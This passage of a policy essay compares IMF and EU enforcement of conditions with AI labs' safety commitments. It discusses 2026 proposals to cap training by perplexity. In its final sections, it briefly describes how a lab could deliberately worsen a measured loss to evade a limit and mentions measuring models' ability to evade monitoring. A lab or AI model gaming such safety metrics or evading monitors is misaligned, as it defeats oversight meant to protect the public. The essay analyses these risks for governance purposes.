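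Terms on the council are a poor fit for studying forgiveness because a programme can easily outlast a two-year seat, and few countries miss a condition, ask for a waiver and sit on the council all at the same time. Seats are also not assigned at random. Governments campaign for them, and one in serious trouble at home may be less likely to win. Even a perfect comparison would measure only favours for temporary members, which may be quite different from how the IMF treats a permanent ally such as Egypt.

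### The lender's own interests

The economist Roland Vaubel argued in the 1980s that the IMF likes to lend because lending justifies its budget and wins it new clients. Its shareholders, the countries that fund it, would like it to enforce its conditions but can't monitor everything it does. If Vaubel was right, enforcement should be strictest in the countries that large shareholders care about most, because they would supervise lending there most closely. Stone found the reverse in Africa and concluded that the shareholders were responsible for the weak enforcement.

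That conclusion is slightly too strong. The test is evidence against the idea that the lender is lax when unsupervised, but staff may also have an interest in pleasing the shareholders who oversee them. Leniency towards America's friends would then serve both staff and shareholders.

In the 96-country study, Stone found that the governments most eager for a programme had fewer categories of conditions than reluctant ones. This counts against another accusation by critics, that the IMF cares more about control than lending. If it did, it should impose the most conditions on governments desperate enough to accept anything. Poorer countries did have more, as an earlier study by Dreher and Jensen had also found. Dreher and Jensen thought that poor countries were too weak to resist, whereas Stone thought that staff considered sweeping reform more necessary there, and the finding is consistent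 with both explanations.

A lender might also keep paying to avoid exposing its own mistakes, since stopping a loan could lead people to ask why it approved the loan. Evidence that programmes are over-ambitious makes this more plausible. Reinsberg and colleagues argue that the IMF's internal procedures produce more conditions than most governments can carry out. The department that knows the country drafts a programme, and specialist departments then add the reforms they care about. Each addition makes success a little less likely, but no department bears the full consequences. Staff told the IMF's own evaluators that the system "rewarded toughness more than realism".

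Indonesia's programme during the Asian financial crisis contained 117 conditions. The IMF's official historian later said that "nobody expected Indonesia to fulfill all 117 of these promises". If IMF staff know in advance that a government will miss some of its conditions, a waiver partly corrects the staff's own work.

The evidence for this is fairly good. In their 2018 draft, Reinsberg and colleagues found that the Board waived a larger share of conditions in programmes that had more of them, after they accounted for the country's starting position, the features of the loan and later shocks. They measured the share of conditions waived, not the number, so the result doesn't only reflect longer lists producing more misses. The pattern was stronger for structural reforms. The Board's waiver rate for these rose from about 5 percent in the mid-1980s to about 30 percent in the mid-2000s, while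 the rate for economic targets stayed around 5 percent.

The published version examines programmes that stopped and never resumed. Of the 668 programmes, 371 were interrupted at some point, and 241 of those never restarted. Programmes that started with more conditions were again more likely to stop permanently, after further controls for donors' influence and the IMF's bureaucratic interests. So the Board did not simply waive any unnecessary conditions that staff had added.

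But staff may ask more of governments they distrust or whose problems run deeper, and those governments would be more likely to miss their conditions whatever the terms. Researchers can control for debt, growth and elections, but much less easily for a negotiator's doubts about a finance minister.

### Why a high waiver rate can mislead

The initial bargaining also distorts any comparison of what happens later. In the invented example below, three governments each carry out the same eight reforms and receive the same amount of money.

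| Government | Conditions it signed | Conditions it met | Conditions waived | Share waived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No powerful friends | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 percent |
| An ally that obtained easier terms | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 percent |
| An ally that expected forgiveness | 16 | 8 | 8 | 50 percent |

If we looked only at waivers, the ally with easier terms would seem to have had no help, because it was favoured when the terms were set, before any condition could be waived. The other ally would seem to have had a great deal of help. It signed a demanding programme, perhaps to impress investors, because it did not expect to have to carry it all out. Pooling the two allies would give a waiver rate of one third (8 of 24 conditions), which is not the actual rate for either ally.

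Reinsberg and colleagues think some governments knowingly accept unrealistic programmes because they expect the IMF to waive part of them later. Researchers can reduce the problem by studying terms and forgiveness together, or by measuring the reforms that governments completed. They can't remove it unless they know what each government expected when it signed.

Labs could face a similar temptation. A company that expects to excuse itself from its commitments later loses little by promising a lot now, so a strict framework may be weaker evidence of its intentions than a modest one it has kept under pressure.

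Researchers also cannot see everything that the staff saw. Suppose the IMF resumes payments to an American ally after four months and to another country, with the same deficit, after ten. The US government may have pressed the IMF on the ally's behalf. The ally's finance minister may also have privately agreed to sack the head of the tax office, and staff may have believed the promise. Published statistics would look the same under either explanation. Even the IMF's own directors did not normally see the confidential briefs and reports from negotiations, according to the officials Stone interviewed.

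This kind of hidden merit could explain some of the political results, but probably not all of them. To explain them all, it would have to be more common among countries that received American aid, but not among those that received French or British aid. In the study of initial terms, it would also have to matter only when a borrower was vulnerable.

### How much each explanation accounts for

Political favour probably explains only a small share of ordinary waivers. The Board approves virtually every waiver that staff request, whether or not the country has powerful friends. Politics could still influence which waivers staff are willing to request, but most look more like the result of programmes whose conditions were too demanding, followed by at least some correction, as in South Korea.

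Much of that evidence concerns structural performance criteria, which the IMF dropped in 2009, the last year in Reinsberg and colleagues' data. Any leniency about structural reforms now happens inside the overall review, where it is much harder to count.

Politics seems to matter more when a programme has gone badly off track. In Africa in the 1990s, ties to France, Britain or the United States were associated with suspensions that were shorter by months, and in some cases by more than a year, while the standard economic measures explained little. Such ties were not rare, since the CFA zone alone has 14 members. In the post-Communist countries, economic results counted for more, although American aid still helped. Applying these estimates to current lending would require fresh evidence, because Stone's data end in 2002.

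The explanation with the least support is that the IMF is simply eager to keep lending. More than a third of the programmes approved between 1980 and 2009 stopped for good, which is hard to explain if the IMF was unwilling to cut anyone off. But some of those governments will have abandoned their programmes themselves, and almost all of these studies test only whether the IMF treated some borrowers better than others, so they would not detect staff being a little too forgiving with everybody. We would need to know how programmes turned out after the IMF forgave a missed condition to detect that kind of leniency.

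## What happened when lenders let missed conditions pass?

No lender has chosen at random which borrowers to forgive and which to punish, so researchers have compared governments that carried out more of their programmes with those that carried out less, and studied countries where the lender kept paying after things went wrong. The comparisons suggest that meeting the conditions made surprisingly little difference to the results. The country studies are more worrying, particularly where governments had learned to expect forgiveness.

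### How much borrowers carried out

Governments have always left part of their IMF programmes undone, and how much they leave varies with the period and the kind of condition.

| Period | What researchers counted | Share carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–78 | Deficit targets in 105 programmes | 60 percent |
| 1983 and 1984 | Deficit limits in 34 programmes | 30 percent, then 19 percent |
| 1992–2016 | Conditions on public spending | More than 80 percent |
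| 1999–2003 | Structural conditions in 43 programmes, on time | 54 percent |
| 2011–17 | Numerical performance criteria | About 90 percent |
| 2011–17 | Structural conditions, on time or late | 80 percent |

The two oldest sets of figures come from studies that Dreher reviewed in *IMF and Economic Growth* (2004). Gupta, Schena and Yousefi compiled the spending data in *Expenditure Conditionality in IMF-supported Programs*, and the figures for 2011–17 come from the IMF's 2018 review.

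The recent rates overstate compliance, as the IMF acknowledges about its own figures. Its database, like the waiver counts, leaves out reviews that the Board never completed. Suppose ten programmes have ten conditions each. Seven finish with nine conditions met each, and three collapse with only three met each. The database would show a rate close to 90 percent, although the governments met only 72 of the 100 conditions.

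A high rate can also mean that the conditions were easy. The 54 percent figure comes from *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2007), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which also graded 1,306 conditions by how much lasting change each would bring about. Fewer than 5 percent would have changed much by themselves, and 43 percent would have changed little or nothing, because they only required steps such as drafting a plan or sending a bill to parliament. Governments met fewer than a third of the most far-reaching conditions on time.

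### Did meeting the conditions help?

The evaluators then checked whether governments went on reforming after the programme in each sector that the conditions covered, such as taxation or banking. Reform continued in about 55 percent of cases, stalled in almost 40 percent and went backwards in the rest. These figures were almost identical whether the government had met a condition, met it late or in part, or not met it at all.

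If that is right, forgiving a missed structural condition usually did little harm, because meeting it would not have achieved much. According to the Bretton Woods Project (2008), a group that scrutinises the IMF and the World Bank, IMF staff objected that evaluators should judge conditions by whether the programme reached its goals, not by later reforms. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office (2008) answered that if programmes were reaching their goals anyway, "it is hard to see how these unfulfilled conditions could have been critical". This is a good answer, but it supports setting fewer conditions more strongly than it supports waiving more of them.

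Gupta and colleagues, all of whom work or have worked at the IMF, found more benefit in a narrower area. They matched spending conditions in 106 emerging and low-income countries with the budgets that followed. Reforms to how governments plan and control spending were associated with higher long-run spending on education, health and public investment, but only when governments implemented the reforms. The two findings are compatible, since budget management is one of the IMF's specialities, and the evaluation office also found more compliance and somewhat more follow-up there than in areas such as privatisation.

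Dreher tested whether compliance helped economies grow, using five-year averages for 98 countries between 1970 and 2000. Countries grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly under an IMF programme than they otherwise would have, and full compliance reduced that loss by only about 0.01 of a point. This effect appeared with only one of three measures of compliance and was only weakly significant statistically. A later version of the paper appeared in 2006.

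However, none of the three measures records whether a government met its conditions. Two depend on how much of the loan it drew, and the third on whether the IMF suspended the programme, so a government that missed a target, received a waiver and collected its money would count as compliant. The study is better evidence about the effect of keeping a programme going than about the effect of meeting its conditions, and it suggests that keeping a programme going made very little difference to growth.

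### Why compliance and success can share a cause

The 2018 review's link between completing a programme and succeeding is hard to interpret because IMF staff treat completion as a sign of "ownership", the government's own commitment to its reforms. A committed government is more likely both to meet its conditions and to repair its economy, so completion and success would go together even if the conditions had no effect.

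An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Half of 200 governments are committed to reform. A committed government has an 80 percent chance of meeting a condition and an independent 80 percent chance of recovering. For the others, both chances are 30 percent.

| | Governments | Recovered | Share that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the condition | 110 | 73 | 66 percent |
| Missed it | 90 | 37 | 41 percent |

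Enforcing the condition would not raise a country's chance of recovery, because the condition has no effect on either kind of government. Someone who saw only these results might wrongly conclude that enforcement would raise that chance by 25 percentage points.

The severity of a crisis can bias comparisons in the opposite direction. In Dreher's simplest comparisons, compliance sometimes seemed to reduce growth, perhaps because the countries in most trouble needed the money most and so tried hardest to comply. The negative effect disappeared when Dreher tried to remove such distortions with instruments, which are factors that affect compliance but should not affect growth in any other way. But the instruments for one measure of compliance were press freedom and foreign investment, and foreign investment could easily help an economy grow whether or not its government complies. The instruments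 did pass a statistical check, which is somewhat reassuring.

The World Bank's experience raises the same problem. *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000) examines 220 reform programmes supported by adjustment loans, which pay governments to change their policies rather than to build things. Some measures of the Bank's effort were closely related to whether a programme succeeded, but the Bank tended to put more effort into programmes that eventually failed. Once Dollar and Svensson allowed for the effect of a programme's prospects on the Bank's effort, that relationship vanished, while the borrower's domestic politics was still related to success.

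Mourmouras, Ivanova and colleagues (2003) reached a similar conclusion about the IMF in *What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?* Strong special interests, political instability, inefficient bureaucracies and ethnic divisions were all associated with weaker implementation. Neither the IMF's effort nor the number or type of conditions made a material difference.

That conflicts with the finding by Reinsberg and colleagues that long lists of conditions were linked to later trouble. They also found no robust effect of political instability or the quality of the bureaucracy. The studies measure implementation differently, so they may disagree less than they appear to. On either account, much of a programme's outcome depended on something already in place before anyone missed a target, either the government's politics or the number of conditions it had accepted. A stricter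 Board would therefore probably have rescued fewer programmes than the simple comparisons imply.

### Argentina in 2000 and 2001

Averages can hide individual disasters, and Argentina's is the best known. The government had fixed the peso at one US dollar since 1991, which had ended hyperinflation but kept Argentina from devaluing to help its exporters. Much of the country's debt was also in dollars. A recession began in 1998. The IMF had kept lending despite missed deficit targets in the 1990s, and in March 2000 its Board approved a new three-year loan of about $7 billion.

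The recession continued, tax revenue fell short of expectations and private lenders became nervous. In January 2001 the Board roughly doubled the loan, to about $14 billion, and accepted looser deficit targets. The government still missed the first-quarter target. In May the Board granted a waiver and paid out about $1.2 billion.

Over the summer Argentines began pulling their savings out of the banks. The government passed a law requiring a balanced budget, which meant cutting wages and pensions during a slump. In September the Board increased the loan again, to about $22 billion, and paid out some $5 billion at once. By December the government was again far from its targets, and the IMF declined to complete the next review. Within weeks the president had resigned amid deadly riots and Argentina had defaulted. It abandoned the fixed exchange rate in January 2002, and output fell by about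 11 percent that year.

In *The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (2004), the evaluation office concluded that the IMF had supported an unsustainable policy for too long, and that the money it lent in 2001 could have done more good if used to soften the exit from the fixed exchange rate.

The waiver in May did harm by buying time for a policy that could not work, but it did not cause the crash. A refusal would probably have brought the default and devaluation forward by several months, and meeting the target would have required even deeper cuts during a recession. The IMF's payments in May and September left Argentina roughly $6 billion deeper in debt, and it still had to give up the fixed exchange rate. The Board treated the missed target as a setback on the way to recovery, but it was stronger evidence that the plan had failed.

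### Kenya's reform for sale

Kenya's dealings with the World Bank are in some ways more troubling, because the government did what it had promised and then undid it. According to *The Failure of Conditionality* (Collier 1997), Kenya promised the Bank the same agricultural reform in return for aid four times in fifteen years, and reversed it each time after receiving the aid.

Kenya and its donors repeatedly negotiated over the trade in maize, the country's staple food. A state board dominated the trade, and the government restricted private traders from moving maize between districts. Donors wanted an open market, which they expected to be cheaper and more efficient. Control over the trade gave politicians jobs and favours to hand out, and they also worried about shortages. They therefore had good reason to liberalise while a loan depended on it and to restore the controls afterwards.

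Suppose, with invented numbers, that each loan is worth 10 to the government and that it loses political support worth 2 for every year it keeps markets open. If it sells the reform once and keeps it in place for fifteen years, it gains 10 and loses 30. If it sells the reform four times and reverses it after a year each time, it gains 40 and loses 8. If the lender refused to pay for the reform a second time, the government would profit less but would still not keep its word, since selling the reform once and reversing it after a year leaves it 8 ahead. To get the government to keep its word, the lender would have to spread the money over the years in which the reform stays in place.

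This may not appear in a count of waivers, because a government can meet a condition on the day of payment and break it later, so every individual loan may look successful. The Bank was lenient when it agreed to lend again in return for a reform it had already paid for. Staff may have hoped that a new minister would be more sincere, and refusing would also have meant withholding money for years from a poor country that needed it.

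Kenya lifted its controls on maize prices and movement at the end of 1993, after donors had suspended much of their aid for about two years. The suspension was also about corruption and democracy, and the economy was in crisis by then, so the case is not a clean test of whether withholding aid works. But paying for the same reform repeatedly over the previous fifteen years had not achieved as much.

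### When patience was the better policy

Senegal is a better example of what waivers are for, because its exports depended heavily on groundnuts and phosphates, whose prices the government could not control. The IMF Board granted it three waivers of numerical criteria during the period covered by a 2002 report from the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, and two of them followed outside shocks.

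Senegal's government reformed its policies in bursts, followed by relapses. But after the CFA franc's devaluation in 1994, it quickly contained the inflation that followed and reduced its deficits, and the economy grew by 5 to 6 percent a year. The devaluation and later debt relief contributed more to these results than the waivers did. The waivers let money keep flowing to a broadly sensible programme after setbacks that the government had not caused. Stopping payment would have added a financing gap to a fall in income, and it would have taught the government nothing, since no government can guarantee good export prices.

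Rigid conditions can also do harm. Senegal's programmes from 1994 required the government to raise revenue or cut spending to make up for any budget shortfall caused by low groundnut or cotton prices. The evaluators pointed out that this seemed to rule out a larger deficit even when the price fall was temporary, and that it could lead to hasty measures at odds with long-term growth.

A prior action for the Philippines' 1994 loan required the government to widen its value-added tax, and it passed the law on time. Opponents challenged the law in court, and the wider tax did not take effect until 1996. A slower legislative procedure might have avoided the challenge, so the tax could have taken effect sooner if the government had met the condition a little late.

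The case for strict enforcement also depends on the lender having chosen the right policy. Jamaica stopped borrowing from the IMF in 1996 and rejected its advice to let the currency fall sharply and close weak banks. Instead, it ran large budget surpluses before interest payments. IMF staff doubted that Jamaica could sustain them, but it did, and it stopped its debt problem from getting worse, although growth stayed weak for years. The evaluators thought it was "not obvious" that the IMF's strategy would have been better.

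### What borrowers learned to expect

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's 2002 *Report of the IEO on Prolonged Use of IMF Resources* compares prolonged users, which borrowed repeatedly and had spent roughly seven years in ten under IMF programmes, with countries that borrowed more briefly. Between 1992 and 1998, 49 percent of prolonged users' ordinary loans broke down irreversibly, against 36 percent for the other countries. Yet the Board had waived a somewhat larger share of the prolonged users' structural criteria. The report cautiously suggests that more of these waivers were mistakes.

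The pattern did not hold for the cheaper loans to low-income countries, where programmes for prolonged users broke down about as often as those for other countries. The pattern also does not prove that waivers caused the failures, because a country with intractable problems will borrow repeatedly and miss its targets.

Pakistan provides more direct evidence. None of the waivers it had received since 1983 was for an outside shock or a technical problem. In December 1996 the Board granted it seven at a single review, despite major departures from the agreed policies, and the programme broke down soon afterwards. Many Pakistani officials told the evaluators that they had expected the IMF to provide money eventually, either through waivers or a new loan soon after the old one broke down. They said this expectation had weakened the incentive to reduce the budget deficit, which averaged more than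 6 percent of GDP in every five-year period from 1971 to 2000.

Officials have some motive to blame the IMF for their own government's failures, but their account fits the record well. It also shows why counting refusals can make a lender look stricter than it is. Over four-fifths of Pakistan's programmes between 1992 and 1998 broke down irreversibly, and the IMF paid out less than half of the money it had committed. If a new loan soon follows each breakdown, however, the government loses some time and money but has little reason to fear a lasting refusal.

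In the Philippines, repeated programmes encouraged the view that the government could readily renegotiate its commitments, and each review became an occasion to renegotiate them. Opinions in Senegal were mixed, which makes sense if the reason for a waiver affects what people learn from it. A government that receives a waiver after overspending learns that it can overspend, whereas one that receives a waiver after a collapse in export prices learns that the IMF will help with bad luck.

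On this evidence, most of the lasting damage came from governments expecting forgiveness rather than from single waivers. One bad waiver can be expensive, as Argentina's was, but the loss is roughly the money and time spent on a failing plan. The expectation of forgiveness affects every later programme, including decisions a government makes before it has missed any condition. This effect would be hard to detect in the statistical studies, because they mostly compare programmes with one another, and a belief that the lender will always lend again would weaken all of a country's programmes at once.

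Such expectations may not be permanent. Pakistan's 2000 loan required more reform at the start and held back more of the money until later, and the government carried out the reforms well. The evaluators could not tell how much the stricter terms had helped, because the government was also strongly committed to reform by then. Dawn (2026) reported in February that Pakistan had met almost all its numerical criteria for the end of 2025 but was behind on its structural benchmarks.

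## Do precise conditions prevent evasion?

Governments have tried writing exact conditions for decades, which has mostly settled arguments about who missed a target but has done much less to make anyone meet it. Exact conditions are one obvious remedy if borrowers learn to expect forgiveness, because they are meant to leave no room to argue about whether a borrower, or a lab, has met them.

### The 3 percent limit

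The European Union has a very clear limit on budget deficits: 3 percent of GDP, set by the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added deadlines, as well as fines for countries that use the euro. The European Commission, the EU's executive, assesses each case. National ministers, meeting as the Council, then decide whether a deficit is excessive and what the country must do about it.

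Germany had pressed hardest for the pact and was among the first countries to break it. Germany and France exceeded the 3 percent deficit limit in 2002, and in the autumn of 2003 the Commission asked the Council to move both a step closer to fines. On 25 November the ministers failed to reach the necessary majority and instead suspended the procedures in return for promises of savings. The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled that ministers could not replace the official procedure with their own arrangement. But it also held that the Commission could not challenge their failure to reach a majority, so nothing compelled the ministers to take the next step toward fines.

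Nobody disputed that the deficits were above 3 percent, so vagueness did not cause the lapse in enforcement. The ministers were judging colleagues who might one day judge them, and two of the countries concerned were the largest in the euro area.

In 2005 the EU kept its deficit limit but widened the exceptions. Previously, a recession had normally excused a country only if its economy shrank by at least 2 percent in a year. After the change, any fall in output or a long period of very slow growth could count. If a deficit was only slightly and temporarily above the limit, ministers also had to weigh "other relevant factors", such as research spending, public investment and the costs of European unification, which Germany could take to include its own reunification. There was a decent case for the change, since many economists had thought the original pact too rigid because it could force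 governments to cut spending in a slump. But the EU made the change while its two largest offenders were still over the limit.

After the euro crisis, the EU tried to make fines for excessive deficits harder to block. From 2011, a fine that the Commission recommended took effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it. The first major test came in July 2016, when the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. Spain's 2015 deficit was 5.1 percent of GDP against a target of 4.2, and Portugal's was 4.4 percent when it should have been below 3. Each country faced a fine of up to 0.2 percent of GDP, but the Commission recommended fines of zero and the ministers agreed. The reform had limited the ministers' power to block fines but left the Commission discretion over what to recommend. That spring, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker,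 had explained its patience with France by saying "because it is France".

Leniency may have been the right decision in 2016, since Portugal and Spain both brought their deficits below 3 percent by their new deadlines, although economic recovery helped. *Bunching at 3 Percent*, by Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender, found that the limit moved government balances toward a 3 percent deficit, reducing the number of very large deficits but also the number of surpluses. A numerical limit can influence behaviour even when nobody pays a fine, because voters and investors can see who has missed it.

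### Meeting the number on paper

A government can also meet an exact target without achieving the target's purpose. In 1997, the year used to decide which countries could adopt the euro, France Télécom paid the French government a lump sum worth nearly half a percent of GDP to take on the pensions of many of the company's staff. The payment reduced that year's deficit to 3.0 percent of GDP, while the pensions fell due over the following decades.

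William Easterly gave a general explanation in *When Is Fiscal Adjustment an Illusion?* (1999). A government's finances depend in the long run on its net worth, which is its assets minus everything it owes, but a lender that demands a smaller deficit usually measures only new debt. A government that is still as keen to spend now as before can meet the target by selling assets, neglecting its roads or taking on obligations that don't count as debt. This leaves it no richer. Easterly found signs of this in countries that were borrowing from the IMF and the World Bank.

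In the EU, some of the evasion shows up in a simple identity:

change in debt = deficit + stock-flow adjustment.

The adjustment covers everything that changes a government's debt without counting towards its deficit. Suppose a government borrows 4 percent of GDP and uses a quarter of the money to buy new shares in a loss-making state railway. Because shares are an asset, the official deficit may be only 3 percent of GDP, although debt has risen by 4 percent of GDP.

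Many stock-flow adjustments are innocent. A fall in the currency, for example, makes foreign debt more expensive to repay. But *What Do Deficits Tell Us about Debt?* (2006), by Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff, found that governments under the pact's rules used these adjustments as a substitute for deficits, especially for the part of the deficit that a recession causes. Governments have the most reason to hide borrowing in a recession, when real cuts hurt most, but there is no reason for exchange-rate changes to follow this pattern. The EU also limited debt to 60 percent of GDP but had no workable way to enforce that limit at the time, so governments could avoid fines by adding borrowing to their debt without counting it in the deficit.

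A more precise definition of the deficit would prevent one such form of evasion but not others. Togo's case suggests that a better defence is to give someone outside the government the discretion to examine the accounts. Togo's target was exact, but it worked only because someone had that discretion.

### More detail at the IMF

The IMF made its reform conditions more exact after 2000. Staff had often relied on vague review clauses, which let the Board judge a government's progress later without specifying beforehand what would count. By 2004 such clauses were rare, as specific conditions had replaced them. This is partly why ordinary loans approved in 2003 and 2004 had 21 to 23 structural conditions a year, up from 16 to 20 in the late 1990s, even though the IMF was trying to ask for less.

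Governments now had a clearer idea of what they had to do, but the Board did not waive a smaller share of their structural criteria, and in ordinary loans the share rose. IMF staff did not attribute the waivers to the added detail, though a reform with an exact form and date is easy to miss by a few days. Among other changes, countries with weak records made up 25 to 30 percent of the ordinary borrowers in 2001 and 2002 and almost 65 percent in the next two years. This can explain only part of the rise, because the waiver figures stop in 2003. Staff conceded that no wording can fully prevent "purely nominal implementation", such as a government passing a law and never enforcing it.

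By January 2009 the IMF was considering abolishing performance criteria altogether. Programmes would still have targets, but missing one would not stop payments, and the Board would judge at each review whether something else made up for it. According to the IMF's *Conditionality in Fund-Supported Programs* (2009), the number of waivers and missed benchmarks raised doubts about whether the existing system was an effective way to monitor programmes. A waiver could embarrass a government and worry investors even when the Board was satisfied with the programme as a whole. Some governments put off asking for help because they found the conditions burdensome.

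The Board adopted half of this. It kept performance criteria for numbers such as the deficit but ended them for structural reforms. It has since monitored those reforms with benchmarks and reviews. The waiver rate for reforms therefore fell to zero, even though governments did not have to complete any more reforms than before.

The change's other effects are hard to judge because the compliance figures from before and after it count different things. It presumably saved governments some embarrassment over small delays, but it also ended a useful public record of missed reforms.

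### Acting before the money arrives

Prior actions solve a different problem by requiring a government to act before the Board approves the money. There is then no missed condition to excuse, and the lender doesn't have to predict whether the government will keep its word.

Prior actions have a modest record. The IMF's guidance warns staff not to set them as arbitrary "litmus tests" of commitment, and governments that complete many of them have not kept their other promises any better. That comparison is slightly biased against prior actions, because staff demand more of them from countries with weak records, which were more likely to break their promises anyway. Still, it seems safest to assume that a prior action secures only the step itself, and even that may be reversed, as happened repeatedly in Kenya.

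The euro is an unusually good test because the same deficit limit, 3 percent of GDP, applied before and after countries joined. Before 1998, a government that missed it risked exclusion from the currency. Italy cut its deficit from about 7 percent of GDP in 1996 to 2.7 percent in 1997, helped by falling interest rates and a one-off "tax for Europe" that it later partly refunded. Once countries had joined, they faced a fine that ministers had to impose on one another. This was apparently much harder than refusing to admit a country, and ministers never fined a member for an excessive deficit.

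Requiring governments to meet a condition before they receive a benefit doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, as France Télécom's payment shows. Greece qualified for the euro on a reported 1999 deficit well below 3 percent of GDP, but a 2004 revision put the figure above that limit. By then Greece had joined the euro, and the EU had no way to reverse that. A test needs more careful checking when the benefit that follows is irreversible than when the test can be repeated.

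### When AI models outgrow a number

A fixed test of AI can lose its meaning within months, whereas a deficit of 3 percent means much the same thing from one year to the next. One benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to a text reposted by 53AI, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. METR, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

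Once every new model passes a test, the test can no longer distinguish a model that has barely reached a dangerous ability from one far beyond it. The lab then has to treat every model as dangerous or go back to weighing other evidence, as Anthropic had to do in biology. A saturated test can still prompt a precaution, as happened when GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, but only once. The tests could not help OpenAI decide how much stronger its safeguards needed to be for the next model.

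Thresholds based on computing power have become outdated in a different way. California's AI safety law defines a frontier model partly as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that. The law's exact definition might therefore miss several of the world's most capable models, depending on how one counts later training.

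### A speed limit based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a number that might last longer. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Its logarithm, also called the loss, is

−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

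where N is the number of tokens (the words and word fragments a model works with) and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69. Lower is better.

Developers measure log-perplexity after pretraining, before they teach the model to solve problems and behave like an assistant. It has no ceiling that models are about to hit, and a lab can calculate it without judging what counts as "significant" help. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction, and expects more of them as models reach a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on limits and not cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI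 proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

OpenAI also published the scores of 13 of its own models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. A model line would have taken eleven months to cross Pachocki's window at the old pace but would take about seven weeks at the new one, which leaves very little time to agree on tests and build a safety case. The acceleration might be partly an artefact, since OpenAI measured it on a small amount of text from its own code.

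Labs' scores are hard to compare because labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the terms in the formula add up to 1,400 for each before dividing by N, the number of tokens. One lab splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and gets a score of 1.08. The other splits it into 2,000 and gets 0.70. A shared limit of 0.75 would stop only the second lab, although its model is no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this difference would stop Anthropic first. Labs could fix this fairly easily by using the same text and dividing by the number of characters instead. OpenAI staff quickly replied that they had not proposed a specific formula.

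Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. The table uses the figures Faisal reports. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the limit of 0.89 is invented.

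| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score | Under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 | Stopped |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. These examples fit a wider pattern. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of the company's progress in that period came from later training.

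Kaplan also thinks labs could game the number. Companies usually cheat on a test by making a model look better, but here they would want it to look worse. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Kaplan argued that a lab could adjust its training to worsen the loss while barely reducing the model's real ability. For instance, it might hold back the kind of text used in the test until a later stage of training. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks pretraining perplexity is otherwise harder to game than most alternatives.

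An honest lab could also cause problems by putting more effort into reinforcement learning because nobody had limited it. Kaplan considers this the riskier stage for alignment, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. The lab would comply with the limit while the danger grew elsewhere, like a government that moves borrowing out of the deficit.

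A limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress if closed models behave like open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that capability scores among open-weight models with the same perplexity still rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts the result would hold once labs had a reason to put all their effort into later training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites Anthropic's point that labs could spend the wait finding better ways to train, so progress might jump when the limit was lifted.

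Some of these criticisms address a cruder plan than OpenAI's, since Pachocki wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would add three measurements: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover far more of what people worry about, but Anthropic and METR had struggled to measure the last one precisely. Kaplan's version would be harder to game, but it would bring back much of the judgment that perplexity was supposed to remove.

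The number was also the most exact part of OpenAI's proposal. Pachocki's condition for passing a limit is a monitoring milestone that nobody has yet defined. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed perplexity on 30 November. But Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. The EU had answers to all three questions in 2003, but they were not enough to prevent evasion.

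### Where sharper wording is worth the effort

Precise wording works best at preventing disagreements about meaning. If OpenAI had defined long-range autonomy by a named test and a score, it could not have decided at the release of GPT-5.3-Codex that its extra safeguards covered fewer models than readers thought. It would have had to apply the safeguards, openly fail to meet its own requirement, or amend the text. Outsiders would notice any of these more easily than a reinterpretation of the existing text.

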